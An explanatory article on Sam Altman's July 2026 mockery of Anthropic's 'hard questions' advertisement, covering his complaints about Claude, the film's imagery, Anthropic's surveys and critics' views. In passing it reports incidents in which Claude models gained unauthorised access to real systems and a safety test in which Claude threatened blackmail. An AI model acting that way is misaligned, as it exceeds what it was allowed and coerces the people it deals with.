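# Sam Altman's July 2026 criticism of Anthropic's "There's hope in hard questions" advertisement and of Claude

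## What Altman said, and the companies involved

In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, mocked an advertisement by Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. The advertisement promotes Claude, Anthropic's AI system, under the line "There's hope in hard questions". It runs worried questions about AI over sombre pictures before turning hopeful. Altman wrote on the social network X that he had taken it for satire. He also said that Claude had become less reliable and that Anthropic was restricting its users' access. Most of the press coverage was about the joke rather than these two complaints, although outsiders can check the complaints.

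### The two companies

Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. It became widely known in late 2022, when it released the chatbot ChatGPT. A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, an article for the news site Futurism, unkindly calls their wish to focus on safe AI a key part of the company's "mythology". TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* warns readers that Altman is not a neutral observer, then notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used to be OpenAI's vice president of research.

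The companies sell much the same products: chatbot subscriptions, a coding tool (Claude Code at Anthropic, Codex at OpenAI) and access to their models for other firms' software. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might have come later without their rivalry. A customer who gives up on Claude because it seems unreliable is quite likely to start paying OpenAI instead, so Altman had a commercial reason to make the complaint whether or not it was true. Anthropic also has an interest in looking like the more careful company.

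Altman had also criticized Anthropic's advertising in February 2026, when he called an earlier set of advertisements "clearly dishonest" (Fortune, 2026). His complaint about access was already part of that dispute, as Çelebi (2026) shows in *Altman accuses Anthropic of restricting access to Claude Code*. The two companies also disagree about policy. Two weeks after the satire post, Stan's (2026) *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* described Altman presenting the AI race as a contest between democracies and authoritarian states, while Anthropic pressed for tighter controls on chip exports.

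### The Claude models

"Claude" is the name of both a family of AI models and the chatbot and tools that run on them, so a claim like "Claude has got worse" is harder to test than it seems. Three models are relevant to the dispute.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, with strong safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag restricted requests and answers. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, and only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use it. Some requests that Fable 5's safeguards block are answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, even though the user chose Fable 5. Passing a flagged request to a different and usually weaker model is known as a fallback.

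Opus 4.8 was still widely used in July 2026, though. The payment-card company Ramp estimates which AI models businesses use from the billing data of 70,000 companies. In its figures for that month, which the software developer Simon Willison published on his blog, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of spending on Anthropic's models and Fable 5 for only 8.0%. Willison thinks this supports the idea that Fable 5's cost had made it less popular. If Fable 5 costs more per request, its share of use was probably even smaller. The figures cover companies paying by card, and private subscribers may have behaved differently. Still, a business customer who complained about Claude that July was more likely to be using Opus 4.8 than Fable 5, the new flagship. Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, came out on 24 July, too late to have any bearing on Altman's remarks.

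### The order of events

Both companies had a busy few weeks before Altman's post, and some of what happened is relevant to what he may have meant by "access".

- 12 June: three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed what Caffier (2026), in *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted*, calls a de facto ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic did not choose this restriction.
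- 9 July, a Thursday: Anthropic posted the advertisement. OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, according to Every's *The Urge to Merge ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). OpenAI had been dealing with Washington too: that morning Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, reported on its discussions with American officials.
- 11 to 12 July: the advertisement went out on television during the World Cup quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland. On the Sunday, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had extended access to Fable 5 on its paid plans until 19 July.
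- 13 July, a Monday: Altman posted his remark about satire.
- 14 July: Futurism published Landymore's article. A day later IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's New AI Ad Is So Disturbing* (2026) put the advertisement's views on X alone at 3.3 million.

Altman posted at about 5.20 on Monday afternoon in California, when it was already Tuesday in London. The time comes from the post's ID number, in which X encodes the time of posting. Landymore quotes a viral joke about the advertisement's gravestones before writing that "even" Altman joined in, which can suggest that the joke came first. The joke's ID number dates it to about forty minutes after Altman's post, though other people had certainly criticised the advertisement before he did.

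### The joke

Altman wrote "i thought this was satire", in his usual lower case. TechRadar's headline changes "this" to "it", so the line circulates in two versions with the same meaning. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, paraphrases the post as a joke that Altman first assumed the advertisement was satire because it looked so unusual.

Altman's remark seems best taken as a report of his first impression, which no record could disprove. He was also criticizing Anthropic for making the advertisement so solemn that it looked like a parody of the company. He gave no argument for this in the remark, though a one-line joke hardly needs one. Many viewers reacted similarly and many did not. TechRadar found comments under the video ranging from "dystopian marketing slop" to "the greatest commercial I've ever seen".

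### The complaint about reliability

Only a paraphrase of Altman's other remarks can be found, with no firm date, so it is unclear whether he made them together with the joke or separately. TechRadar and The Free Press Journal report the joke but neither complaint.

According to the paraphrase, Claude had become less reliable. This could mean, among other things, that the service's uptime (the share of time it works) had fallen or that its answers had got worse. Either can happen without the other, and they require different evidence. A log of outages would show whether uptime had fallen, while checking whether the answers had got worse would require running the same tasks on the same model at different times.

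The word "become" also matters, because it implies that Claude used to be better. The paraphrase includes no start date for the decline, outage figure, test result, named incident or comparison with OpenAI's own products, so the complaint as it stands is an assertion by a competitor.

The complaint did not originate with Altman. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported in April that users on several forums were saying Claude had suddenly got worse. One of them, a senior director at the chip maker AMD, wrote that it could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering". These earlier complaints make the July one less surprising. But even if they were accurate, they do little to confirm it, because they were written almost two months before Fable 5 came out and so were about older models.

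### The complaint about access

The other complaint was that Anthropic was restricting its users' access. In a loose sense, this was almost certainly true, because Anthropic itself had announced restrictions. Under the terms that Willison quotes from 12 July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on Fable 5, after which they had to buy credits or switch to another model. The offer also had an end date. Mythos 5 was not available to the general public, and Fable 5's safeguards blocked some requests.

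It is unclear which restriction Altman had in mind, and the possible ones have different causes and deserve different judgements. Willison says Anthropic originally limited Fable 5 on its subscriptions because it was short of computing power, which is different from keeping a model from the public because the company thinks it is dangerous. The government imposed the June ban. Treating these restrictions as one can make Anthropic look very restrictive without saying anything false. The paraphrase includes no evidence from Altman on this point either.

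Press accounts describe one of these remarks, sharper than the rest, as a jab about users being "silently downgraded". Only those two words are available, and "jab" suggests that Altman may not have meant them as a careful statement of fact. Still, whether Anthropic did this is a question of fact.

The charge holds only if a user gets a weaker model or a deliberately weakened answer and isn't told. Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 fairly clearly meets the first condition, since a customer who picked the stronger model gets the weaker one. Whether it meets the second depends on what the customer sees on screen when the switch happens. The charge fits the weekly cap much less well. A subscriber who uses up the Fable 5 allowance does move down to a cheaper model, but under terms Anthropic had already published.

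The phrase also doesn't fit neatly under either of Altman's two complaints. If a company swaps in a weaker model without telling customers, they see Claude get worse for no apparent reason and may well call it unreliable without realizing that their access has been restricted. Some apparent declines in quality could therefore be unnoticed limits on access, though they could also come from ordinary faults or harder tasks.

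### Anthropic's response

Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly to any of these remarks. Its silence is weak evidence of whether it accepted the criticism, because companies often ignore a rival's jokes and answering the complaints would have drawn more attention to them.

Anthropic pleased its customers that week by resetting the usage allowances of all Claude users after GPT-5.6 Sol came out. Every reports that some observers saw this as an attempt to stop users from leaving for OpenAI. Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex and ChatGPT, reposted the announcement with the comment "I smell fear". Nothing connects the reset to Altman's remarks.

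The nearest thing to an answer came a month later, in a statement by Amodei that Willison (2026) quoted on 16 August, though Amodei was not replying to Altman. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause. He blamed "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry that goes back decades. Some people had urged Anthropic to run a glitzy, upbeat campaign, but he did not think that would win the trust back. The statement works as a defence of sombre advertising in general, but it does not address whether Claude had become less reliable or harder to get.

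## The advertisement and the campaign around it

The short film that Altman joked about shows a series of pictures over sparse piano music while different voices ask questions about AI. *Anthropic prompts hope for the future*, an article in the advertising trade publication shots, describes the pictures as stills. Nobody in the film explains what Claude can do or why anyone should pay for it. Most of the argument about the film concerns a few moments when a particular picture is paired with a particular question.

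### The dark half

The film opens on a burning house, apparently before the first question. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions*, which quotes an unusually long stretch of the script, describes a sharp piano note at the start and gives "Can AI be trusted?" as the first question. Landymore places that question over a later image. Visie's *Hope in Hard Questions*, an entry in an online catalogue of commercials, lists the house and, immediately after it, a child absorbed in a smartphone in the dark.

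The question "Can AI be trusted?" accompanies a shot of a crowd at a busy intersection, with graphics that track people's faces as if in surveillance footage. The face tracking makes a vague question sound more like one about who will use AI to watch everybody else than one about, say, chatbots inventing facts.

Then a voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" By Landymore's account, the cut to the cemetery follows this line, so the headstones look like a consequence of nobody braking. The speaker does not mention death; only the edit suggests that people might die. Landymore thinks the moment acknowledges the fear that AI could kill everyone, which is the obvious reading. But Visie's catalogue calls it a military cemetery, and if that is correct, the makers could have been thinking of war. The shot is the most disputed in the advertisement, but it takes up less than one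 per cent of the running time if a viral joke that put it at half a second is roughly right.

The Free Press Journal describes two more bleak images, a homeless person asleep on the street and workers inside what looks like a mine, but does not match either to a line of the script. It lists the sleeper between the crowd and the cemetery, and the workers after the cemetery. If the film follows that order, the sleeper may appear while the voice asks about the brakes, and the workers may appear near the questions about work, but both matches are guesses.

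The remaining questions in this half are about who gains from AI. One speaker wonders how to make sure it benefits most people. Another asks, if AI takes almost all jobs, "what does it mean to work?" ContentGrip's *Anthropic’s new Claude film bets on “hard questions” as a brand stance*, written for marketers, quotes a blunter line: "Wait a minute, why do we have to have this stuff?"

### The hopeful half

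About halfway through, the questions turn hopeful. Speakers ask whether AI could help people "stop feeling misunderstood", build connections in the community, or be a better teacher and a better mother. One thinks it may bring cures that people are nowhere near understanding yet. According to shots, this half covers medicine, care, nature and education. The film's images of forests and laboratory researchers presumably belong here, but press descriptions concentrate on the grim images, so it is much harder to establish which images accompany which questions in this half.

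Even the advertisement's hopeful lines are cautious. In *Anthropic Opens the Floor for the Public*, an article for the marketing site DesignRush, Orosa quotes a late line, "We don't want to lose the most beautiful parts of life", which is another worry, put more gently. Another speaker asks, "What if we started to be more human again?" At the end, a person looks out to sea and the words "There's hope in hard questions" appear on the screen. TechRadar gives the final tagline as "keep thinking", which is also the name of the wider brand campaign for Claude.

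The script consists almost entirely of questions and contains very few claims that anyone could prove false. Nobody in it promises that AI will cure a disease or that Anthropic will slow down, so a critic with a specific objection has to direct it at the pictures.

### Who made it and who saw it

The advertising agency Mother London created the film. Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions* credits Myles McAuliffe with directing it, Mother-Made with producing it and the agency Initiative with placing it in the media. Hall (2026), in *Mother's new Anthropic ad*, noted the day after the release that Mother had just won the Film Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions advertising festival for its February advertisements for Anthropic, which mocked the idea of advertising inside chatbots.

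The questions probably came from members of the public, not the agency. *Inviting hard questions* (2026), Anthropic's announcement accompanying the film, says viewers can hear hopes and concerns from people the company has spoken with. If those people supplied the questions, the film's makers chose which ones to keep and what to show beside them, and the person who asked about the brakes may not have had gravestones in mind. The announcement does not explain the choice of pictures, and neither Anthropic nor Mother London had answered a request for comment when Fast Company Middle East published its article.

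Accounts of the advertisement's length differ. Orosa gives it as 90 minutes, evidently meaning 90 seconds, while ContentGrip calls it a two-minute film. One of them may have rounded, or they may have watched different cuts.

The 3.3 million views on X exclude YouTube and the television audience for the World Cup quarterfinal, which may well have been larger. The count also doesn't measure how many people watched to the end. Anyone who scrolled away before the halfway point saw a burning house and a graveyard but not the hopeful part of the film.

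### The research behind the campaign

Publicity for the film relies heavily on the number of people Anthropic heard from. Creative Moment's *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?* reports that the film followed conversations with more than 120,000 people worldwide. Fast Company Middle East gives the same figure and says Anthropic "also" polled more than 52,000 people in the United States and surveyed about 81,000 Claude users. If "also" means these were additional people, the total is about 250,000.

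The total much more likely combines the two surveys, which had 51,993 and 80,508 participants, or 132,501 together. That is more than 120,000, though it is odd to round down so far when a higher number would be more flattering. Overlap might explain part of the gap, since an American who uses Claude could have taken part in both.

"Conversations" is a loose description, since the Americans filled in an online questionnaire and the Claude users talked to a chatbot. Anthropic did far less research face to face. It held dozens of focus groups, as well as sessions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes. It also studied anonymised records of how people use Claude, but those people were not being asked about AI.

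#### The American poll

Anthropic (2026) published the results of the American poll, which it calls the Anthropic Public Record, four weeks before the film came out. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed members of its online panel who were aged 16 or over and lived in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or Puerto Rico. YouGov set quotas for age, gender, education and race within each state, and the published percentages are weighted to match the American population.

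The poll's national margin of error is small, at 0.6 percentage points either way, but it accounts only for random sampling error. People who join online panels may feel differently about technology from people who don't, and the poll could not reach anyone who is never online. It is still a serious poll, and some of the results are awkward for the company that paid for it. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list, while 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts.

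YouGov showed respondents 20 possible harms. Job loss worried 64% of them, and 56% worried about cognitive dependency, meaning that people who lean on AI become unable to think for themselves. Misinformation, at 52%, was the only other harm that worried a majority. Anthropic counted people as worried if they chose "somewhat worried" or anything stronger. Respondents also picked criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

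#### The survey of Claude users

Anthropic recruited the other group through Claude.ai. For one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with an account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, according to the company's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Those who accepted came from 159 countries and used 70 languages, although nearly half were in North America or Western Europe. Claude then sorted their answers into categories.

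The interviewees had chosen to use Claude and then to spend time talking about AI, so they don't represent the general public. Anthropic acknowledges that they had already found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. Both factors would tend to make the results more positive, and 67% of the users did view AI positively.

Their most common concern, raised by 27%, was unreliability, such as made-up facts and fake citations. Jobs and the economy came next at 22%, tied with the loss of human autonomy. Existential risk, which includes AI escaping control or wiping out humanity, came last of the 13 main categories at 7%.

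ContentGrip confuses this survey with an earlier test of the interviewing tool when it reports that Anthropic looked at the general workforce, creatives and scientists. In that test, Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals from those three groups, 125 of them creatives.

The two surveys asked about job loss differently, so the threefold gap between them does not measure how much more Americans worry about it than Claude users do. The Americans saw job loss on a list and only had to say that it bothered them, while the Claude users had to bring it up themselves. Some of the gap may still be real. In the American poll, 54% of people who used AI at work every day worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who did not use AI at all.

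#### How the film compares

The film's question about jobs matches the public's main fear, and the face tracking matches another common one. The cemetery is harder to justify on these figures. If it stands for human extinction, the film's most striking moment illustrates a worry that few Claude users raised and that Americans mentioned less often than ordinary misuse. An unlikely or unpopular worry can still be the most serious, and a film doesn't have to divide its screen time according to polls. The question about the brakes also has more support than the image that follows it. When Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% of Americans put prioritising safety over growth among their top three answers, and 27% chose slowing AI development for safety.

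The film also has surprisingly little about users' main complaint, which is wrong answers. The question "Can AI be trusted?" could easily have been about those, but the makers put it over a picture of surveillance.

The user survey does not support either of Altman's complaints about Claude, although some users worried that AI is unreliable and 12% worried that it is too restricted. They were talking about AI in general, months before Fable 5 existed. By unreliability they mostly meant mistakes, and they did not claim that Claude had declined. By restriction they meant things like excessive content filtering.

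### The Hard Questions site and Anthropic's promise

The campaign also has a website, *There's hope in hard questions*, where Anthropic writes that it travelled across the United States to hear people's questions, and where visitors can listen to some of them. Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years for the diagnosis of a chronic illness, asks whether AI will make diagnosis quicker. Other recordings deal with the misuse of AI, the resources that data centres need, and what it will be like for children to grow up with the technology. Fast Company Middle East describes the site as a collection of questions from around the world, but Anthropic's introduction mentions only the American trip. The voices in the film more likely come from these interviews than from the big surveys, since an online questionnaire produces no recordings.

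Visitors can send in their own questions. Anthropic says it wants them because it is a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to weigh the public good alongside profit, and it can't act in the public interest without understanding what the public hopes and fears. It promised to publicly track and report the specific actions it was taking to address the questions, and to be clear about "the ways in which we might fall short of our stated goals".

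Orosa overstates this commitment by describing it as a promise to answer the questions in public and praising it as a measurable one that gives the campaign a built-in check. Anthropic promised to address the questions and report on its actions, which is less than answering each one. The announcement gives no date for a first report and no measure of success. The phrase "might fall short" also commits Anthropic to little, because a general warning written in advance would satisfy it. Unless Anthropic published nothing at all, it would be quite hard to show that it had broken this promise.

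The announcement also does not name anyone to check the reports. It mentions the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside the company that studies AI's effects on society, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic credits with impartial oversight of its public benefit mission, but it does not assign the checking to either. In Anthropic's own poll, Americans trusted independent experts much more than AI companies, so not naming a checker was probably a missed opportunity.

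It is unclear whether Anthropic has published the promised reports. In mid-September, two months after the launch, the announcement still did not link to one, but Anthropic could have published a report elsewhere without updating the announcement. The Hard Questions site had a link labelled "See our progress so far" on the day it opened. Any work shown there that day must have predated the public's questions, but Anthropic could have added more since.

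On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later described changes it had made and said it planned to work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on an independent review. People may have such incidents in mind when they ask whether AI can be trusted. It is unclear whether Anthropic counts these disclosures towards its promise, because it did not specify in the announcement what a report would contain.

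## Whether the advertisement's fear clashes with Anthropic's brand

The idea that the film clashes with Anthropic's brand comes from IBTimes UK. In its article summary, the publication cites unnamed critics as saying that fear-based messaging "misaligns" with the branding of an ethical AI company. Other critics made more specific objections, and several disliked the film because it was so typical of Anthropic.

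### The cemetery

The simplest objection is that the shot of headstones is tasteless. Сизов (2026) writes in *Найновіша реклама Anthropic лякає людей*, an article on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that appears to be translated from TechCrunch, that the headstones look like those of Arlington National Cemetery, where the United States buries its military dead. He quotes a critic who said they could not overstate how awful it was to pair that image with the question about the brakes. He also thinks the shot did the most to make the film backfire.

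If the cemetery is Arlington, the offence is easy to understand. Anthropic used the graves for half a second to make a point about AI, but the people buried there did not die because of AI. Some of their relatives were presumably watching the football when the advertisement aired.

A defender could reply that the question is about stopping a technology that might kill people, and that road safety campaigns have used graves for decades. The makers also seem to have wanted a strong reaction. STALKR, the company that found many of the film's photographs, describes some of them as "outright provocative" in *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) and says the selection was meant to raise questions in the viewer's mind. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the shot, though someone with a relative at Arlington would find it no less tasteless.

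But this objection has little to do with Anthropic's brand, because a car maker or a bank that used the same picture would have received the same complaints.

### The builder as worried bystander

Landymore accuses Anthropic of "putting on its most concerned face" to convince people that it is the industry's good guy. Jeff Beer, who covers advertising for Fast Company, makes a similar objection more gently in Fast Company Middle East. He calls the film's questions compelling but adds that many people find them "a bit rich" from a company leading everyone into AI at breakneck speed.

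The wording of the film gives them some support. "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" is a natural question for members of the public, who have no direct power to slow AI development. Anthropic is one of the few organisations that have that power. When it broadcasts the question without answering it, the "we" makes the company sound as powerless as the public. Landymore says that viewers could be forgiven for mistaking the film for a public service announcement, which normally comes from a body with nothing to sell.

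Anthropic's record on slowing AI development is also mixed. Beer quotes a June 2026 blog post in which Anthropic favoured giving the world a way to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI. That position does not commit Anthropic to stopping. Earlier that year, the company had loosened its safety policy, under which it had promised to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, read that change as a sign to customers that Anthropic was "open for business".

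The objection continued into November, when d'Ancona (2026) wrote *Inside the cult of Anthropic* for the British magazine The New World. He contrasted the company's "pious claims" about averting an AI apocalypse with its stock market flotation and the pace of the technology, both of which he thinks bring an apocalypse closer.

Anthropic usually answers that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, so it is better to have careful developers at the front. If that is right, Anthropic can build the technology and worry about it without hypocrisy. Many engineers worry about what they build, but people generally expect one who is worried enough to stop work. Anthropic's argument for continuing depends on the claim that stopping would achieve little because its rivals would carry on. That claim may well be true, but the film leaves it out, so a viewer who had never heard it would see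 only a company asking others to slow down.

The rest of the campaign is less open to this criticism. In the announcement that came with the film, Anthropic takes responsibility for people's hard questions, writing that "it's our job to address them". The announcement also lists work the company has done, such as researching the inner workings of AI models and giving scientists free access to its own. None of this is in the film, and most of the television audience will never read the announcement.

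Beer does not think a better film would have helped much. He attributes the hostility to layoffs and data centres, and mentions the investor Mark Cuban's suggestion that AI companies tour the country and help towns that may lose jobs. Anthropic did tour the country for this campaign, but to record people's questions.

### Using risk as publicity

Rob Bensinger objected for nearly the opposite reason. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival and wants governments to stop companies from building it. He argues that a company that uses AI risk to polish its image damages honest discussion of the risk, presumably because people who see warnings in advertisements learn to treat all warnings as advertising. He does not think Anthropic is exaggerating the danger.

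Some people already hear such warnings as marketing. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues that talk of extinction helps to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to, because investors want to back the most powerful technology in history and the danger makes AI sound more powerful. Serazio accepts that such a warning can still be sincere. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, he felt the need to add that it was "not a marketing stunt".

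Coxon's remark shows that the suspicion exists, but not that the film caused it. People were accusing AI companies of using warnings of doom as advertising long before July 2026. Testing Bensinger's claim would require finding out whether viewers of the film became more cynical about warnings from scientists who have nothing to sell, and nobody seems to have asked them.

Serazio's argument also fits the film less well than it fits chief executives' speeches. The argument depends on the product seeming powerful, and the film doesn't show what Claude can do. He studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes like empowerment and efficiency. By comparison, a graveyard is an odd choice for advertising a product that helps with tasks like email.

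Khlaaf disagrees with Bensinger about the danger itself. She thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. When the company changed its safety policy, she said it was dropping the "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. The advertisement came out a few months later, so she seems to have been wrong about the marketing, though not necessarily about the policy.

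The best reply to Bensinger is that leaving risk out would also have been dishonest. Anthropic's leaders talk about catastrophe in essays and interviews that relatively few people read. If its World Cup ad had covered only benefits such as better spreadsheets, the company would have told a mass audience less about the risks than it tells specialists.

### Fear followed by relief

The technology commentator Brian Roemmele objected that the film frightens viewers and then offers the brand as relief. The film moves from grim pictures to hopeful questions to the campaign line, an order that matches his description.

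Mother, the agency that made the advertisement, had used a similar structure in its 2025 film for Claude. DesignRush's *Anthropic’s First Ad Campaign Markets Claude AI as the Choice for Enterprises* quotes Felix Richter, Mother's global chief creative officer, as saying that the earlier film acknowledged a "problem-filled present" but presented AI as "the solution rather than another threat". The 2025 film dealt with the world's problems in general, whereas many of the problems in the 2026 film come from AI, so Anthropic is offering comfort about its own industry.

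Marketers know this approach well. Сизов cites a commentator who describes it as a brand taking responsibility for the harm its industry does to show that it is best placed to put things right. Creative Moment makes the related point that advertisers have often used humility to sell things, citing Volkswagen's "Think Small" campaign for the Beetle and KFC's apology after it ran out of chicken in Britain. The KFC comparison is unflattering to Anthropic, because KFC was admitting to a particular failure of its own, while in its film Anthropic admits only that people are worried about AI.

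In the film's defence, a great many advertisements present a problem and then a solution. The hopeful half also promises very little, since its speakers mostly ask whether AI could help. The sales pitch is clearer on the campaign website, where Anthropic says it builds Claude so that people and organisations can answer their own hard questions. A viewer who follows the campaign that far starts with a burning house and ends with a product, with a fairly long list of other people's worries in between.

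### The case for a sombre film

The film's defenders can argue that its questions express fears Anthropic did not invent. TechRadar reports that the voices belong to real people whom Anthropic had spoken to, and the company's polling shows that Americans were worried about AI well before the film came out. But most of the complaints are about the pictures, which the filmmakers chose.

Before the advertisement, Anthropic had already asked on the page introducing the Anthropic Institute how AI would reshape jobs, what threats it would magnify, and who should be told if AI systems began to improve themselves. The film is mild compared with that last question. It is therefore hard to argue that Anthropic adopted a worried tone just for the World Cup, though a critic can still say that it has used fear in its marketing for years.

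Defenders also argue that a cheerful film would have looked evasive. Beer, although he criticises the film, describes the problem as a catch-22: an AI company trivialises serious issues if its advertising is too much fun, and gets accused of being disingenuous if it is too serious. In an August statement that Willison quoted, Amodei said that the promise that AI will cure cancer had become a cliché which most people think is deceptive, and that what would work is "actually curing cancer". He thinks the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they haven't yet delivered on their big promises, and that people should be making that criticism instead of arguing about marketing.

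This is a decent reason not to make a glitzy film, but a weaker reason to make a gloomy one, because if only results win back trust, no film will do it. Anthropic could also have avoided glossy promises to cure cancer without showing a cemetery, as it had in earlier advertisements. Its 2025 advertisement "Problems" presented Claude as a partner in solving problems, according to iSpot, which measures how viewers respond to advertising, and its February 2026 advertisements were comic.

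Some people thought the film was good. Hall called it "pretty captivating", approved of the upbeat ending and gave it 8 on More About Advertising's creative scale, presumably out of 10. She wrote the morning after the release, before the television broadcast and Altman's joke, so the later row cannot have influenced her. Creative Moment's reviewer called it "a damn good ad" and admired the stark pictures on black backgrounds. STALKR, which worked on the film and has an interest in promoting it, reports that the trade magazine Ad Age put it first in a list of five creative campaigns. On YouTube, some viewers found it "profoundly beautiful" and others "pretty horrifying".

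Hall and Creative Moment were mostly judging how well the film is made, while Landymore and Bensinger were judging whether Anthropic should have made it, so their views don't really conflict. A well-made film can still be hypocritical, and the hypocrisy should bother someone like Roemmele more if the film is made well.

### Whether "clash" is the right word

Most of the journalists who criticised the film did not find it surprising, which suggests that it fit Anthropic's brand. Landymore calls it "Anthropic in a nutshell". nostr.ae's *Anthropic's newest ad is creeping people out* (2026) reposts the English wording of the TechCrunch article, which says that Anthropic has consistently tried to depict itself as the ethical foil to other AI companies, and that the film "would appear to be more of the same".

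Even Altman's joke suggests that the advertisement's fear fits Anthropic's brand. In the longer version that Сизов gives, Altman adds that he kept checking whether the account's name was a misspelt imitation of Claude's, to see if it was a parody account. Parody exaggerates what people already associate with its target, so the film would only pass for a parody of Anthropic if people already associated the company with fear.

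So the film fits Anthropic's message, but it fits less well with what many people like about Claude. *Claude Initial deep dive into brand and online discourse*, a report for a journalism course at the University of Wisconsin, used software to classify American social media posts about Claude from January 2024 to August 2026. It found that 46% were positive and 23% were negative. The leading emotions were surprise and joy, which the report links to people discovering what Claude can do. Posts about spreadsheets and office work were 85.3% positive, while a cluster about blackmail, a reference to a safety test in which Claude threatened to reveal an affair, was 11.3% positive.

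These figures need some care, because software will probably classify a post containing the word "blackmail" as negative whatever its author thinks of Anthropic. The report itself warns that such posts may be quoting or explaining the story, not criticising the company. Still, it seems fair to say that people who enjoy Claude mostly enjoy getting things done with it, which the film doesn't address. Anthropic advertises both itself and Claude from one budget, but this film was almost entirely about the company and its worries.

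The word "clash" better describes two other complaints. Landymore and Beer point to the gap between what Anthropic says about danger and how it makes money. The other complaint, which IBTimes UK's unnamed critics may have had in mind, is about method. A company that advertises its ethics invites people to ask whether frightening them is an ethical way to win customers. Beer observes that once a brand has presented itself as the better choice in a divisive industry, people judge all of its later advertising by that standard. He thinks Anthropic had strengthened its "good guy" image in March, when it sued the Trump administration for labelling it a supply chain risk. A company without such an image could have run the same film and faced fewer charges of hypocrisy.

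Whether the film is manipulative depends partly on whether the fear it provokes is proportionate to the danger, because showing people a real danger is not a trick. Bensinger presumably thinks the danger is worse than a half-second of headstones conveys, and Khlaaf thinks the emphasis on catastrophe is misplaced, so they would disagree about how frightening an honest advertisement would be.

### How fear appeals persuade

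Roemmele's objection depends on the technique working, while Сизов thinks it backfired. Psychologists have studied both possibilities in research on fear appeals, which are messages meant to persuade by showing a threat, usually followed by a remedy.

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), by the communication researcher Kim Witte, gives a standard account of how people respond to frightening messages. It proposes that people first judge how bad a threat is and how likely it is to affect them, and stop paying attention if it seems trivial. Otherwise, they judge whether the recommended remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. If both answers are yes, they try to control the danger by doing what the message recommends. If the remedy seems poor, they try to control their fear instead, perhaps by looking away, denying the problem or deciding that somebody is manipulating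 them.

An anti-smoking advertisement that gives the telephone number of a quitting service has all of these parts. The Anthropic film also presents a threat. The headstones suggest that it is severe, and the question about jobs makes it personal, but it is never clear exactly what might happen to the viewer or when.

The remedy is harder still to identify. The campaign invites people to send in their own hard questions. Anyone can do that in a couple of minutes, so it passes Witte's test of whether people could carry out the remedy. It does much worse on whether the remedy would work, because someone afraid of losing a job to AI is not noticeably safer after submitting a question about it to an AI company. Anthropic says it will report on what it does about the questions, but that leaves the remedy up to Anthropic.

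The other possible remedy is to use Claude, or at least to trust the company behind it. This might appeal to people who fear falling behind their colleagues. It makes less sense for those who worry that AI will weaken their ability to think, because using more AI is what they fear. According to TechRadar, one YouTube commenter made roughly this point by calling "keep thinking" a strange tagline for a technology that generally makes people think less.

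#### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) was the largest review of the evidence at the time. It combined 248 independent samples from 127 papers, with 27,372 people in total. The studies compared people who saw a fear appeal with people who saw a milder message or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behavior.

On average, fear appeals worked, but the effect was small. People who saw them scored 0.29 standard deviations higher (d = 0.29) than the comparison group on whatever the message recommended. The average person in the fear group would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. That difference would be easy to miss in any one person.

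The messages worked better when they told people that they could do something effective about the threat, and when they recommended a single action rather than a repeated habit. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired, contrary to what Witte's account might suggest. Even messages without a remedy had a small positive effect on average.

These findings don't support a confident claim that the film's use of fear must have driven viewers away. But they also suggest that a fear appeal with a vague remedy would have only a weak effect, so Roemmele probably overestimates the technique if he thinks it can frighten the public into using Claude. Fear appeals are better at encouraging single acts, such as sending in a question, than habits, and paying for a monthly subscription is closer to a habit.

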